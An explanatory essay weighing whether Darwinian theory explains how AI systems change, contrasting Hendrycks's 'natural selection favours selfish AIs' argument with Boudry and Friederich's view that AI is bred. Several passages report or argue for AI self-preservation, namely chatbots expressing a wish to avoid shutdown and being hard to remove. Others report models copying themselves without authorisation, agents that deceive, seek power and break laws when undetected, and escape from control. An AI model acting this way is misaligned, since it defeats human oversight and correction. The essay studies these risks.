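# Can Darwinian theory explain how AI systems and their culture change? Directed design, inherited learning and selection by markets

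## Cultural evolution theory and how AI systems are made

Cultural evolution is the idea that culture changes by an evolutionary process, so scholars can study it with tools from biology. *Cultural Evolution* (Mesoudi, 2024) defines culture broadly as any information that one individual learns socially from another, including beliefs, skills, norms, languages and the rules of institutions. People differ in what they have learned, they pass it on, and some of it spreads while the rest dies out. The modern theory dates from the 1980s, when Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman, and then Boyd and Richerson, expressed these claims mathematically.

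Several authors now apply the theory to AI systems and to AI culture, meaning the behaviours, values, styles and skills that pass between AI systems, or between AI systems and people. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023, *Nature Human Behaviour*) sets out one programme for doing this. Critics doubt that the theory fits, because engineers design AI systems on purpose and companies decide which ones to keep.

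### A tool that improved over generations

The medieval ancestors of the violin had round openings in the soundboard. Violins made in Cremona in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries have long, slender, f-shaped openings and are louder. Makris, an MIT researcher, and his colleagues studied the sound holes of 470 violins. Wasserman (2025) retells their explanation in *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*. The holes changed in steps small enough to have been accidents in the workshop, and makers kept copying the more powerful instruments, which buyers wanted as concert halls grew. In MIT's *Power Efficiency in the Violin*, Makris grants that the makers may not have known why slender holes helped, but says "they definitely knew what was a better instrument to replicate."

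Wasserman concludes that nobody planned the modern violin. The measurements are consistent with that but can't prove it, because a maker who deliberately lengthened the sound holes slightly with each violin would have left much the same record.

A child gets genes only from its parents, but an apprentice violin maker can learn from a master, a rival or a book. Mesoudi calls learning from peers horizontal transmission, and formal models show that it changes a culture faster than learning from parents does. People also learn selectively and tend to copy prestigious people or the majority. In humans, improvements accumulate, which is how the Moon landing could come 66 years after the Wright brothers' flight.

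### Lewontin's conditions

For a minimal definition of natural selection, most authors go back to the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Differences in fitness: individuals of different types survive and reproduce at different rates in a given environment.
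3. Inheritance: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

As long as all three conditions hold, the population will evolve. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) called this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. He later proposed Darwinian space, which places populations by how closely they match the clear cases.

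Lewontin deliberately required neither a particular mechanism of inheritance nor a struggle over scarce resources. He wrote that cultural inheritance would work as well as genes. Scarcity is unnecessary because even when two bacterial strains have more broth than they need, the one that divides faster will come to outnumber the other.

One experiment he describes used no organisms. Spiegelman and colleagues put strands of RNA, a molecule related to DNA, into a mixture with an enzyme that copies them. Occasional copying errors produced mutants. When the mixture held a chemical that interferes with copying, the ordinary strand took 4.1 minutes to double in number, while one resistant mutant took 2.0. If they started in equal numbers and the ingredients lasted, the mutant would outnumber the ordinary strand by about 1,450 to 1 after 41 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute,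 so their proportions stayed the same. A variant's fitness therefore depends on its environment, and changing the environment can create or remove selection.

A Darwinian process stops if any one of its conditions is missing. Buskes (2013), in *Darwinism Extended*, uses the solar system as an example. The bodies around the Sun varied in speed and distance, and gravity sorted them. Some crashed, some flew off into space, and those in stable orbits remained. But because planets have no offspring, the sorting could never build on its own results. Buskes treats that kind of accumulation as the mark of a Darwinian process.

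A selectionist account, meaning one that meets Lewontin's conditions, explains a change in a population by the unequal success of inherited variants. It need not assume that ideas are gene-like units that copy themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) explains that a selectionist account of tools requires only that tools vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some types spread because they suit local needs better. Few researchers in the field still believe that cultural replicators are widespread.

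### Blind and directed variation, and the germ line

Biologists distinguish the genotype, the inherited instructions in an organism's DNA, from the phenotype, the body and behaviour that develop under those instructions. In the standard Darwinian picture, variation is blind because mutations change the genotype regardless of what the organism needs, and the environment only affects which variants survive and spread afterwards. Variation is directed when someone or something aims at improvement, so that new variants arise more often in that direction. For example, a violin maker produces a blind variant when the knife slips, and a directed one after working out that longer sound holes make a violin louder and cutting them longer.

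Who or what does the selecting is a separate question. In natural selection, drought, predators and disease determine which individuals leave offspring, and no agent steers the outcome. In artificial selection, people choose. Wasserman recounts that Darwin distinguished methodical breeders, who aim to produce a new breed, from those who breed from their best dogs with no thought of altering the breed. Darwin believed that this second, "unconscious" kind of selection had mattered more. He wrote that whoever first favoured a pigeon with a slightly larger tail never dreamed that its descendants would become fantails. Both kinds of breeder can work with blind variation, because they wait for a promising animal to be born and do not design it.

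In Lamarckian inheritance, individuals pass on to their descendants traits they acquired during their lifetimes. It is named after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. *Lamarck's Two Legacies*, by Lamm and Jablonka, reprints his two laws of 1809. The first is that use strengthens an organ and disuse weakens it. The second is that offspring inherit these gains and losses. Lamm and Jablonka add that not everything that happens to an animal counts as "acquired" in Lamarck's sense. A meerkat that learns to handle scorpions has acquired something, but a shattered bone is only damage.

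In animals, a barrier normally blocks such inheritance. Eggs and sperm descend from a separate line of cells, the germ line, and what the rest of the body learns or builds up does not change their DNA. The German biologist August Weismann proposed this barrier in the 1880s and tested it by cutting the tails off rodents, whose pups still had full-length tails. Koonin and Wolf (2009), in *Is evolution Darwinian or/and Lamarckian?*, point out that the test was not quite fair to Lamarck, who had written about useful changes, not mutilation. They also describe an exception in bacteria, many of which can cut a piece of DNA from an attacking virus, store it in their own genome and use it to recognise that virus again. Their descendants inherit the resistance.

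### How a language model comes about

The dispute centres on large language models, AI programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. A model's abilities depend on its weights, often billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Laboratories differ in the details and often return to earlier steps, but they usually build a model in the following order.

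For pretraining, the first stage, engineers choose a network design and gather a huge body of text. Brinkmann and colleagues note that by 2023 some models were learning from hundreds of billions of words. The network's weights start as random numbers. A training program runs a passage through the network, compares the predicted next word with the word that actually follows, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the network can reproduce the grammar, knowledge and prejudices of the people who wrote the text. Because the program adjusts a single set of weights rather than choosing among a population, this correction is not selection, though it may look like it.

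A pretrained model continues text and is not yet much use as an assistant. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on smaller sets of examples or on people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces several answers to the same request, people mark the ones they prefer, and training makes answers of that kind more likely. Brinkmann and colleagues compare the model to a student who offers several solutions and the raters to teachers who pick the best. This training can have effects the raters did not expect. After it, some chatbots expressed stronger political views and a stronger wish to avoid shutdown.

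Distillation passes skills and habits from one model to another without copying any weights. Developers collect many answers from an existing model, the teacher, and train a second, often smaller model, the student, to reproduce them.

Developers then test the candidate versions on standard sets of problems and look for dangerous or unwanted behaviour. They drop some versions, send others back for more training, and release one or a few. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download and alter them. Later the developer replaces the model with a successor, a system that takes weights, data, methods or text from an earlier one. A chain of such systems is a lineage.

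The table lists what a selectionist could point to at each step. These are candidates only.

| Step | Variation | Inheritance | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Different data, network designs and random starting weights | Patterns in human text, and in any earlier model's text mixed in with it | Choice of texts for the training data |
| Fine-tuning | Several answers to one request; different training recipes | Weights of the pretrained model | Ratings of the answers |
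| Distillation | Different teachers and different answers | The teacher's behaviour, by way of its answers | Choice of teacher; removal of poor answers |
| Testing | Rival versions of a model | Weights of the versions that go forward | Test scores and the developers' decision |
| Release | Rival products; altered copies of published weights | Copied weights; output that ends up in later training data | Choices by users and companies |
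| Replacement | The old model and its possible successors | Weights, data, methods or text from the old model | The decision to retire one model and build on another |

### The machine culture framework

Brinkmann and colleagues define machine culture as culture that machines mediate or generate. They argue that intelligent machines are changing all three Darwinian properties of culture at once: variation, transmission and selection.

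Their main example of new variation is the game of Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo, which had improved on human play by playing against itself, beat the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would have played its 37th move in the second game at 1 in 10,000. Judged by a later program, the quality of professionals' decisions had barely risen between 1950 and 2016, but it climbed soon after the match. Professionals also began to play moves unlike both AlphaGo's and those of earlier players, so they had not simply memorised the machine's moves.

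The paper's example of transmission is chatbots, which learn from human writing and then teach people. Both machines and people select. Recommendation systems filter what people see and so what they learn, while people choose among machines through feedback in training and through the market. In 2023 the model LLaMA drew attention because its small size made it cheap to run, and ChatGPT did well because it was easy to use and helpful.

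The programme is still active. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) comes from the Max Planck research centre where several of the original authors work. It used a cultural transmission experiment and a simulation to show that people can learn, understand and preserve strategies that a machine discovered if, among other conditions, the strategies are easy enough to pass on and visibly better. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) restate the framework and propose analysing training on human feedback as cultural selection on AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) presents the framework alongside a rival view from Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans, who compare large models to markets, bureaucracies and the printing press, technologies that reorganise what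 people have already made.

Most of the machine culture article concerns how machines influence human culture. The case for treating AI systems as a changing population in their own right rests on its shorter passages about people selecting machines. The article presents its table of likely effects as tentative conjectures. Its definitions are also looser than Lewontin's. It defines selection as any change in how common a trait is that comes from differential adoption, and it allows variation to come from "random and guided exploration". Mesoudi lists as an open question whether AI amounts to a third form of evolution, alongside genetic and cultural evolution.

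### Three differences from evolution in the wild

Developers design the variants, so the variation is directed. A laboratory that wants a model to write better code gathers code, builds exercises with checkable answers and rewards correct solutions. The new version is therefore likely to be better at coding before any customer has compared it with a rival. Buskes lists guided variation as one of the two common objections to Darwinian accounts of culture, and AI development looks like a strong case of it. Critics argue that if a variant is already better when it appears, its designers' knowledge explains the improvement and leaves little for selection to explain.

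A model's successors can also directly inherit what it acquires in training. Training changes the weights, and developers copy those weights when they build the next version on the last. A model has no counterpart to the germ line, a protected set of instructions that stays unchanged while the working system learns. Distillation goes further and passes on only behaviour, not the weights. The inheritance of acquired traits is the other objection Buskes lists, though scholars disagree about whether to call it "Lamarckian".

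Finally, selection in markets and laboratories determines which AI systems continue. Unlike a drought, which selects among plants without purpose, testers, managers, customers and regulators choose for reasons such as price, usefulness, safety and the law. They can also foresee some of the consequences and change their criteria. Reproductive success is also less clearly defined for AI systems than for organisms. A company can run a popular model on thousands more machines and still build its next one from something else, or it can use an unreleased model to train a whole family of products.

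## The case that AI systems evolve by natural selection even though they are engineered

Authors who apply natural selection to AI argue that AI systems evolve even though engineers design the variants, successors inherit trained traits and companies choose which systems continue. Later authors adopt the version of this argument that Hendrycks (2023), of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gave in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. The paper mainly concerns future AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

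He argues that AI systems will meet the conditions for natural selection, and that selection will then favour selfish systems, which spread at people's expense. A reader can accept the first claim and still doubt the second, because evolution also produced worker ants, which spend their lives looking after the colony instead of breeding.

### Many systems, copied features and unequal success

Natural selection needs variation, so it could not act on AI systems if one laboratory built every advanced system to a single design. Hendrycks imagines such a world, in which a well-meaning company called OpenMind works out how to build human-level AI and sells it at a price that discourages anyone from developing another. He considers this highly improbable because armies, firms and private users will adapt general models to their different needs, and because a group of different models usually makes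 fewer mistakes than a single one. He also cites Fisher's theorem from population genetics, under which a population adapts faster the more its members vary. Several companies already sell rival models, and outsiders alter the ones with published weights, so the premise that AI systems vary is hard to dispute.

Hendrycks renames inheritance "retention" and requires only that each version resemble the one before it. Developers can achieve this by copying weights or by adding features to an existing model, much as Google keeps revising the code of its Chrome browser. A new model can also imitate an old one's behaviour. Even when developers train a model from scratch, they reuse network designs, datasets and training environments that worked before. Retention doesn't require one system to give birth to another. Hendrycks points out that the Price equation, a formula for how the average of a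 trait changes between generations, requires only similarity.

Almost any technology would pass a test this loose. In an appendix, Hendrycks gives stricter conditions, taken from Godfrey-Smith, that together guarantee evolution by natural selection. A trait must vary and must affect how much information a system leaves behind. Later versions must also retain the variation "without developmental bias", which means that the process of making them doesn't systematically push the trait in one direction.

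Engineers often push new versions in a particular direction. Suppose companies copy cautious models twice as often as reckless ones, while engineers working to a deadline make every new version a little less cautious than the last. The population may grow more reckless even though selection favours caution. AI development will therefore often fail the stricter conditions for natural selection. Those conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so selection can still be at work, though copying rates alone won't show how the population is changing.

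Hendrycks uses "fitness" to mean how widely a system spreads, whether people copy it, imitate it or run more of it. One of his examples is Internet Explorer. Microsoft used its monopoly to give the browser an advantage and kept users from removing it, but it became slow and insecure, failed to display many pages properly, and people left it. Microsoft issued the last version in 2022 and now offers Edge, which runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome. Users determined which browser designs lasted, even though programmers had created the features on purpose.

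Hendrycks expects that being useful will raise an AI agent's fitness, and that merely appearing useful will too. Being hard to remove might also raise it, because a system embedded in a company's daily operations is more likely to survive than one that is easy to switch off.

### Who makes the variants and who chooses among them

Lewontin's conditions require individuals to differ, but they don't restrict how the differences arise. If a chemist had designed and built the resistant strand in Spiegelman's RNA experiment, it would have taken over the mixture just as fast.

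The conditions do not restrict what does the selecting either. A breeder, a set of tests or a market can be part of the environment in which some types outdo others. In the RNA experiment, researchers added the chemical that favoured the resistant strand, and Lewontin still used the case to illustrate selection.

Hendrycks goes further and sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection. He quotes Godfrey-Smith's remark that artificial selection "is not of theoretical importance within biology itself", but his main reason is that the selectors have little freedom. A company may have the formal power to choose a safer and less capable model, but it loses customers if its rivals don't do the same. He argues that most such choices follow from competition, not from what would most improve safety. He is willing to count selecting an AI system for competitiveness as natural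 selection, which on this view drives nearly all industrial AI development.

Godfrey-Smith's remark gives Hendrycks less support than he needs. A population may change by the same process whoever does the selecting, but the results can differ greatly, as wolves and lapdogs do. The argument from constrained choice is stronger, though it depends on how strong the competition is. A firm with a comfortable lead can choose safety, and a law that binds every firm removes the competitive disadvantage of doing so. Hendrycks accepts this. He writes that global coordination could thwart natural selection, and he urges companies and governments to attempt it. Critics object that the meaning of "natural selection" changes at this step, and they dispute whether many independent buyers select in the way a breeder does.

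Hendrycks compares three generations of AI as evidence that competition already shapes the field. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. In the 2010s, AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. It could easily have beaten Deep Blue, but its decisions were much harder to follow. Large language models then had abilities that their developers had not foreseen. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had got it to explain how to build a bomb. Hendrycks argues that developers gave up some transparency and control at each step to gain performance.

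That history is consistent with competitive selection but is only weak evidence for it. It would fit equally well if engineers had learned that one method works better than another, without any less successful lineage dying out.

### Breeders, ecosystems and the speed of AI evolution

In an April 2026 article on evolvable AI in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels keep the distinction that Hendrycks drops. According to the abstract, which The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* reprints, an AI system is evolvable when its components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. Ordinary training adjusts a model under a fixed learning rule, but in an evolvable system the rule could vary too, and successors could inherit the versions that worked.

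They describe two ways this could happen. In the breeder scenario, people set the criteria for fitness and control which systems reproduce, as in the domestication of dogs or wheat. In the ecosystem scenario, human control erodes and systems spread because they are good at spreading, through blind selection in an open environment, as in the wild.

The abstract lists developments that push AI towards open-ended evolution, including programs that search for better models or prompts by evolutionary methods, agents that reward or deploy themselves, and AI that writes code for robots and other software. The three authors suggest that the result could be a major transition, a change in the kinds of unit that evolve. Such transitions are rare, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight in nearly four billion years.

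Proponents of the evolutionary case think learning and design do not weaken it, because both make evolution faster. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute in Hungary, says in a press release that an organism's descendants have to wait for random mutations to produce something useful, whereas an evolvable AI system could pass on what it had learned and improve itself by design. Each round of selection would therefore begin with better candidates. Steels called the potential speed "deeply alarming". Hendrycks similarly argues that evolution depends on the number of generations, not years. A human generation takes decades, but he imagines AI systems that modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour.

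In *Reply to Boudry*, part of an exchange of letters with a critic who considers today's AI systems domesticated, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that domestication does not make AI safe. As AI systems grow more complex, people will have to judge them by what they do in tests, and tests are poor at catching rare disasters. If a system fails catastrophically once in a million uses, ten thousand trials have only about a 1 per cent chance of revealing the failure, so a breeder can select a dangerous system while believing it is safe.

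Müller and colleagues also describe how the breeder scenario could turn into the ecosystem scenario. A system that deceives people gains leverage over them, which it might use to gain new abilities, including the ability to copy itself with variations that its copies inherit. They cite research in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting, and other work in which models copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They grant that evolution did not produce these abilities. Copying alone is also not enough for natural selection, which needs differences between the copies. As a remedy, they propose central human control over the reproduction of AI systems. According to the press release, this control must be "absolute and complete".

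Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but think regulators can't act on it until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. To tell whether a system has become evolvable, they propose checking for replication, heredity, variation and selection in the whole system around a model, as well as asking whether the model itself is capable, biased or deceptive.

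### Trained models as a Darwinian population

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) gives a more exact account of what would count as evolution. A task ecology is the range of tasks a model faces and how often it faces each. The trait that evolves is the model's encoding, meaning the distinctions between states of the world that affect its output. For example, if a model's answers never depend on whether a proof is valid, its encoding merges valid and invalid proofs.

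In this account, the individuals are whole trained models, and their lineages are what persists or dies out. The weight adjustments during a single training run belong to a model's development, much as growth belongs to an animal's, and do not count as selection. Dalla Riva shows that models form a Darwinian population if, over some period, four conditions hold:

1. Descendant models inherit substantial structure from their parents, such as weights, network design, training recipe or data.
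2. Lineages differ in their encodings because of modifications that their descendants inherit.
3. The better a lineage is likely to perform in use, the more likely people are to keep it, copy it, distil it or build on it.
4. That success reflects the performance of the whole model across the relevant tasks.

The proof is short because the conditions supply heredity, variation and differential reproduction almost directly. Changes to the network design or the mix of data, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback all count as mutations. They count even when they are deliberate, because the theory requires only a probability that a parent with one encoding will have a descendant with another.

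To predict how such a population changes, Dalla Riva adds further assumptions. The tasks stay roughly the same over the period. A model's encoding stays fixed while it is in use. Its fitness depends only on how well it performs, whatever else is in the population. Developers choose parents with a probability proportional to fitness, and the next generation depends only on the present one. The population then follows a standard equation from evolutionary theory:

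$$x_j' = \frac{1}{\bar F}\sum_i x_i F_i Q_{ij}$$

Here x_i is the present share of type i, F_i is its fitness, and F̄ is the average fitness. Q_ij is the probability that a descendant of type i belongs to type j, and x_j′ is the expected share of type j in the next generation.

Design can change a population of models alongside selection. Suppose half the models write careful code and half write sloppy code. If developers are twice as likely to build on a careful model, and descendants always resemble their parents, the careful share rises from 50 to 67 per cent in one generation. If developers have no preference, but engineers turn 40 per cent of the sloppy models' descendants into careful ones, the careful share rises to 70 per cent. If both happen, it rises to 80 per cent.

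The equation allows for directed variation, and design can speed up the change, as Müller and colleagues maintain. But in this example, design alone produces slightly more improvement than selection alone. A population can therefore meet every condition for natural selection even when selection contributes less to its improvement than design does.

Dalla Riva regards directed engineering, distillation and borrowing between laboratories as harmless departures from the assumptions as long as they only speed up the search for the same target. The prediction fails if engineers change the target, if the tasks shift quickly, or if a model's fitness depends strongly on which rivals it competes with. All three seem likely in a commercial market, where customers' wants change and a model that impressed customers last year may have no buyers once a cheaper rival appears.

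Dalla Riva also ran the process on very small language models, using translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Dante's *Commedia* and the *Communist Manifesto*. Selection weakly but persistently reduced the models' average error over the generations. The changes stayed within the range predicted by the theory 96 per cent of the time, close to the expected 95. Selection was built into the experiment, so the results support the mathematics but don't show whether companies choose models in this way. Dalla Riva thinks the assumptions are more plausible for laboratory populations like these than for commercial markets, and offers the result as a framework for experiments.

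### Whether selfish traits follow

Hendrycks calls a system selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Lions that kill a rival's cubs don't intend to spread their own genes, and neither does the liver fluke that drives an ant up a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. By this definition, a program may be acting selfishly when it does a job well enough to put someone out of work, or when it helps people develop more capable models that happen to be harder to interpret.

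With a definition this broad, selection is almost certain to favour some selfish systems, because many ordinary commercial successes leave somebody worse off. The alarming prediction that successful systems will deceive people, seek power and resist shutdown is narrower and needs its own argument. Hendrycks offers one based on constraints. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught. The two may behave alike most of the time, but when an undetected crime would be profitable, only the second can commit it. Its owner then does better, which leads others to copy the agent.

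The argument is weakest on detection. If auditors, customers or courts often catch such agents and their owners face heavy penalties, the stricter agent is fitter. Hendrycks expects detection to get harder as AI systems become more capable and less transparent. This is a forecast about technology and institutions, and Lewontin's conditions don't determine whether it is right.

He also considers whether the mechanisms that make animals and people cooperate would restrain AI. Reciprocity works while each side has something to offer, and he doubts that humans would have much to offer far more capable machines. Kin selection favours helping relatives, and AI systems are less closely related to humans than cows are. Group selection favours loyalty within a group, which for AI agents might mean loyalty to each other. Moral reasoning would protect people only if there were moral truths to discover,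 those truths were good for humans, and AI systems chose to act on them. These arguments show that cooperation with humans isn't guaranteed, but not that it is unlikely while people still build the systems, pay for them and can refuse to run them.

Later versions of the case are more careful about the step to selfishness. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, treats this step separately from the claim that the conditions for natural selection apply, and says only that natural selection "often favors selfish characteristics". In the abstract that The Living Library reprints, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry tie cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation to the ecosystem scenario. Drawing on decades of digital evolution experiments, they report that selfish replication reliably produces such behaviour even in very simple systems. Their prediction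 therefore depends on who controls reproduction, the distinction Hendrycks sets aside.

The task ecologies result does not support the prediction of selfishness. In that model, selection pushes lineages to preserve the distinctions their evaluators test for, so they become more accurate. The model also assumes that a system's fitness does not depend on its neighbours. Hendrycks's argument requires that it does, because he relies on the biologist John Maynard Smith's point that a population of altruists is unstable. The first few selfish individuals in such a population prosper because they have many altruists to exploit.

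Selfish-looking behaviour in today's models also does not show that selection produced it. *Instrumental succession*, an article from August 2026, attributes apparent self-preservation in language models to imitation of human writing, which is full of people trying to stay alive. Training on human feedback is another possible source, since it strengthened some chatbots' expressed wish to avoid shutdown. To credit selection, researchers would have to show that developers kept or copied some models more often because those models had more of this tendency, and that the successors inherited it.

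## The case that AI systems are bred, not naturally selected

Dogs, like wolves, meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. They differ in temperament, puppies take after their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are gentle and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich base their reply to Hendrycks on this comparison. They accept that AI systems can evolve by natural selection in Lewontin's minimal sense, but deny that selfish systems are the likely result as long as people decide which systems to copy and continue.

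### Bacteria, dogs and models in Darwinian space

Lewontin's conditions are a yes-or-no test, but populations can meet them to different degrees. In his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith calls any collection of things that can evolve by natural selection a Darwinian population, and separates paradigm cases from marginal ones. He places these populations in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions are features that affect how much natural selection can build.

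One dimension is the accuracy of copying, which must be high enough for successes to last but not perfect. In cells with a nucleus, such as a dog's, repair mechanisms hold errors to about one per ten billion DNA letters copied, or fewer. Another dimension is the smoothness of the fitness landscape. On a smooth one, small changes in design make small differences to success, so a population can improve step by step. Two more are whether individuals succeed because of their own features or by luck, and whether they have a separate germ line.

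Boudry and Friederich discuss three more features that are important for technology: whether traits pass only from parents to offspring or also between contemporaries, whether change comes in small steps or in leaps, and how much intelligent agents direct the process.

A population can be marginal for several reasons. Empires grow and shrink without clearly reproducing. Most computer viruses copy themselves without mutating, so selection has no new variants to act on. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) defends Godfrey-Smith's further claim that paradigm cases involve reproductive competition, in which one individual's reproductive success reduces another's.

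| Feature | Bacterial population | Dog breed | Model family |
|---|---|---|---|
| New variants | Mostly random mutations | Random mutations and new combinations of the parents' genes | Mostly deliberate changes to data, design and training |
| Size of changes | Usually small | Usually small | From light fine-tuning to a complete redesign |
| Source of inherited traits | One parent cell, and often genes from other bacteria | Two parents | An earlier model's weights; data, methods and text from many others |
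| Separate germ line | No | Yes | No |
| Main cause of success | Growth and survival in the surroundings | Breeders' choices | Developers' and customers' choices |

Bacteria are close to the paradigm case in most respects, though they lack a germ line and often exchange genes. A dog breed differs from it mainly because people choose the parents, while a family of AI models differs from it in every row of the table.

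Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens when developers borrow freely from one another and lines of descent mix. Bacteria are a reason for caution, because they pass genes between lineages and still evolve resistance to antibiotics. Borrowing makes it harder to credit a success to one lineage, but it doesn't stop selection. Boudry and Friederich put more weight on direction by intelligent agents, which they call the most important difference between AI and standard examples of natural selection.

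### Dennett on how culture became less Darwinian

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the same scheme in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) to argue that human culture has been "de-Darwinizing" over its history. *Explaining Top-Down Minds from the Bottom Up* (Delarivière, 2017) describes the two kinds of design in the book. Evolution works from the bottom up, by blind trial and error, while people who understand a problem work from the top down, with foresight and reasons. Over time, evolution produced creatures capable of top-down design.

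Dennett placed culture on three axes: how top-down the design is, how directed the search for new variants is, and how much the people involved understand. At one extreme of all three, people copy songs, rituals and superstitions without much thought. At the other, they write legal codes, standardise languages and redesign instruments, knowing what each change is for. The violin makers of Cremona fall in between, since they could recognise a better instrument without knowing why it was better.

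Boudry and Friederich argue that if human intelligence has partly replaced natural selection, greater intelligence should replace it further, and that even AI systems that escaped human control might plan their own development. They call this tentative and speculative.

Dennett's scheme has critics. *Mental Evolution* (2017), a review of Dennett's book, objects that he lets nearly every interesting parameter of natural selection vary, which can make it hard to say what the theory rules out. *Top-Down Intelligent Design* argues that software and people evolve together without a goal, and rejects the idea that software is designed from above. It holds that programs spread when they earn their users an income, and that people develop these programs further.

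The history of AI also fits the trend less well than the history of law or aircraft does. Engineers understood the rules in Deep Blue but understand much less about how a large language model reaches its answers. On Dennett's axis of comprehension, the change from written rules to trained networks moved AI back towards the Darwinian end. Boudry and Friederich concede this, and compare an engineer who can't see inside a model to a breeder before modern genetics.

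### Two meanings of natural selection

Boudry and Friederich's central objection is that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. His argument has roughly this form:

1. Any population that meets Lewontin's conditions evolves by natural selection.
2. AI systems meet those conditions.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures.
4. AI systems will therefore tend to become selfish.

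Step 1 uses "natural selection" in a sense that includes breeding, but step 3 is plausible only for blind selection. In the wild, an animal that protects itself and secures food will nearly always leave more offspring than one that doesn't, whereas in a kennel the breeder chooses which animals reproduce. Dogs satisfy the first two steps, yet in many breeds people have selected for the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich don't object to calling breeding "natural selection", as long as the term keeps the same meaning throughout the argument.

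The objection defeats this inference, but it doesn't show that AI systems will be docile. That depends on what their breeders want and how much choice competition leaves those breeders.

Hendrycks thinks competition leaves AI developers little freedom to put safety first. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation and nuclear energy became safer under competition. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, regulators set standards, and failures are expensive. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Some early critics of nuclear energy predicted that competition would lower safety standards, but the standards rose.

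They also give two reasons why AI may be harder to regulate. A nuclear reactor has a limited number of well-understood ways to fail, such as losing its coolant, while a general AI system could fail or be misused by criminals in countless ways. Engineers also understand reactors better than they understand language models. They argue that neither difference makes selection blind, because a system with many uses will face many tests, all set by people with some foresight. That is a fair point about blindness, but the comparison with aviation is reassuring only where customers and regulators can see failures and punish them.

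### Designing the variants and choosing among them

Intelligent agents can direct evolution by designing variants and by selecting which ones continue. Boudry and Friederich consider selecting more consequential, because even when variation is random, the people doing it decide which traits to select for.

For example, the mutations that make dogs gentle arose blindly, but breeders made gentleness common. Computer viruses can show the reverse. A programmer may design every version carefully, but once the viruses are spreading, the versions that antivirus software misses survive. Over many generations, hard-to-detect viruses will accumulate even if the programmer had no interest in that trait.

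Their ranking is most convincing when many small changes add up. When there are only a few generations and each is a major redesign, the designers' choices may explain most of the outcome. Selectors are also limited to the variants that someone has made.

### "Selfish" genes and dangerous dogs

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins metaphorically described genes as agents scheming to make more copies of themselves. He stressed that genes "selfish" in this sense can build unselfish animals. The metaphor is useful because it directs attention to what benefits from a trait, which helps explain, for example, why a habit or belief that harms people can still spread among them.

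Cocker spaniels have floppy ears because people like them and breed dogs that have them. One could also say that the dogs' genes manipulate breeders by producing ears that people find irresistible. Boudry and Friederich regard this description as technically correct but useless, because the breeders' preferences already explain the ears. The language of selfish replicators is useful mainly where no intelligent agent does the selecting.

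Müller, Steels and Szathmáry raise a harder example in their April 2026 article. They ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis to contain more THC, its main intoxicating ingredient. Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026) that this is the familiar problem of addiction and that the purposes involved are still human. He is right that the plant's genes add nothing to the explanation. But the example shows that breeders can get exactly what they select for and be worse off, and the same could happen with a chatbot that people choose for its flattery.

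Boudry and Friederich define domestication by control over reproduction, whatever the animal's temperament, so a domesticated animal can still be dangerous. By that test, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. The American Bully XL is fully domesticated, though some dogs of the breed endanger even their owners. If an army bred AI systems to kill as efficiently as possible and controlled which ones continued, those systems would be domesticated too.

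### Breeding for intelligence

The 2026 exchange began when Müller and colleagues argued that domestication offers little reassurance about AI because AI breeders select for a different kind of trait. Breeding cows for richer milk or corn for larger ears doesn't make them harder to control, but AI developers select for cognitive capacity, which may help a system evade control. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's press release *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, thousands of years of breeding made animals more controllable, whereas selection for intelligence is expected to make AI systems more able and more likely to deceive people and escape.

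Boudry replied with the example of chess programs. Developers have selected these for playing strength for decades, and the programs now far outplay every human but have become no harder to control. He argues that intelligence does not by itself produce a desire to survive or dominate. Someone must program that desire, or thousands of generations of blind selection must produce it.

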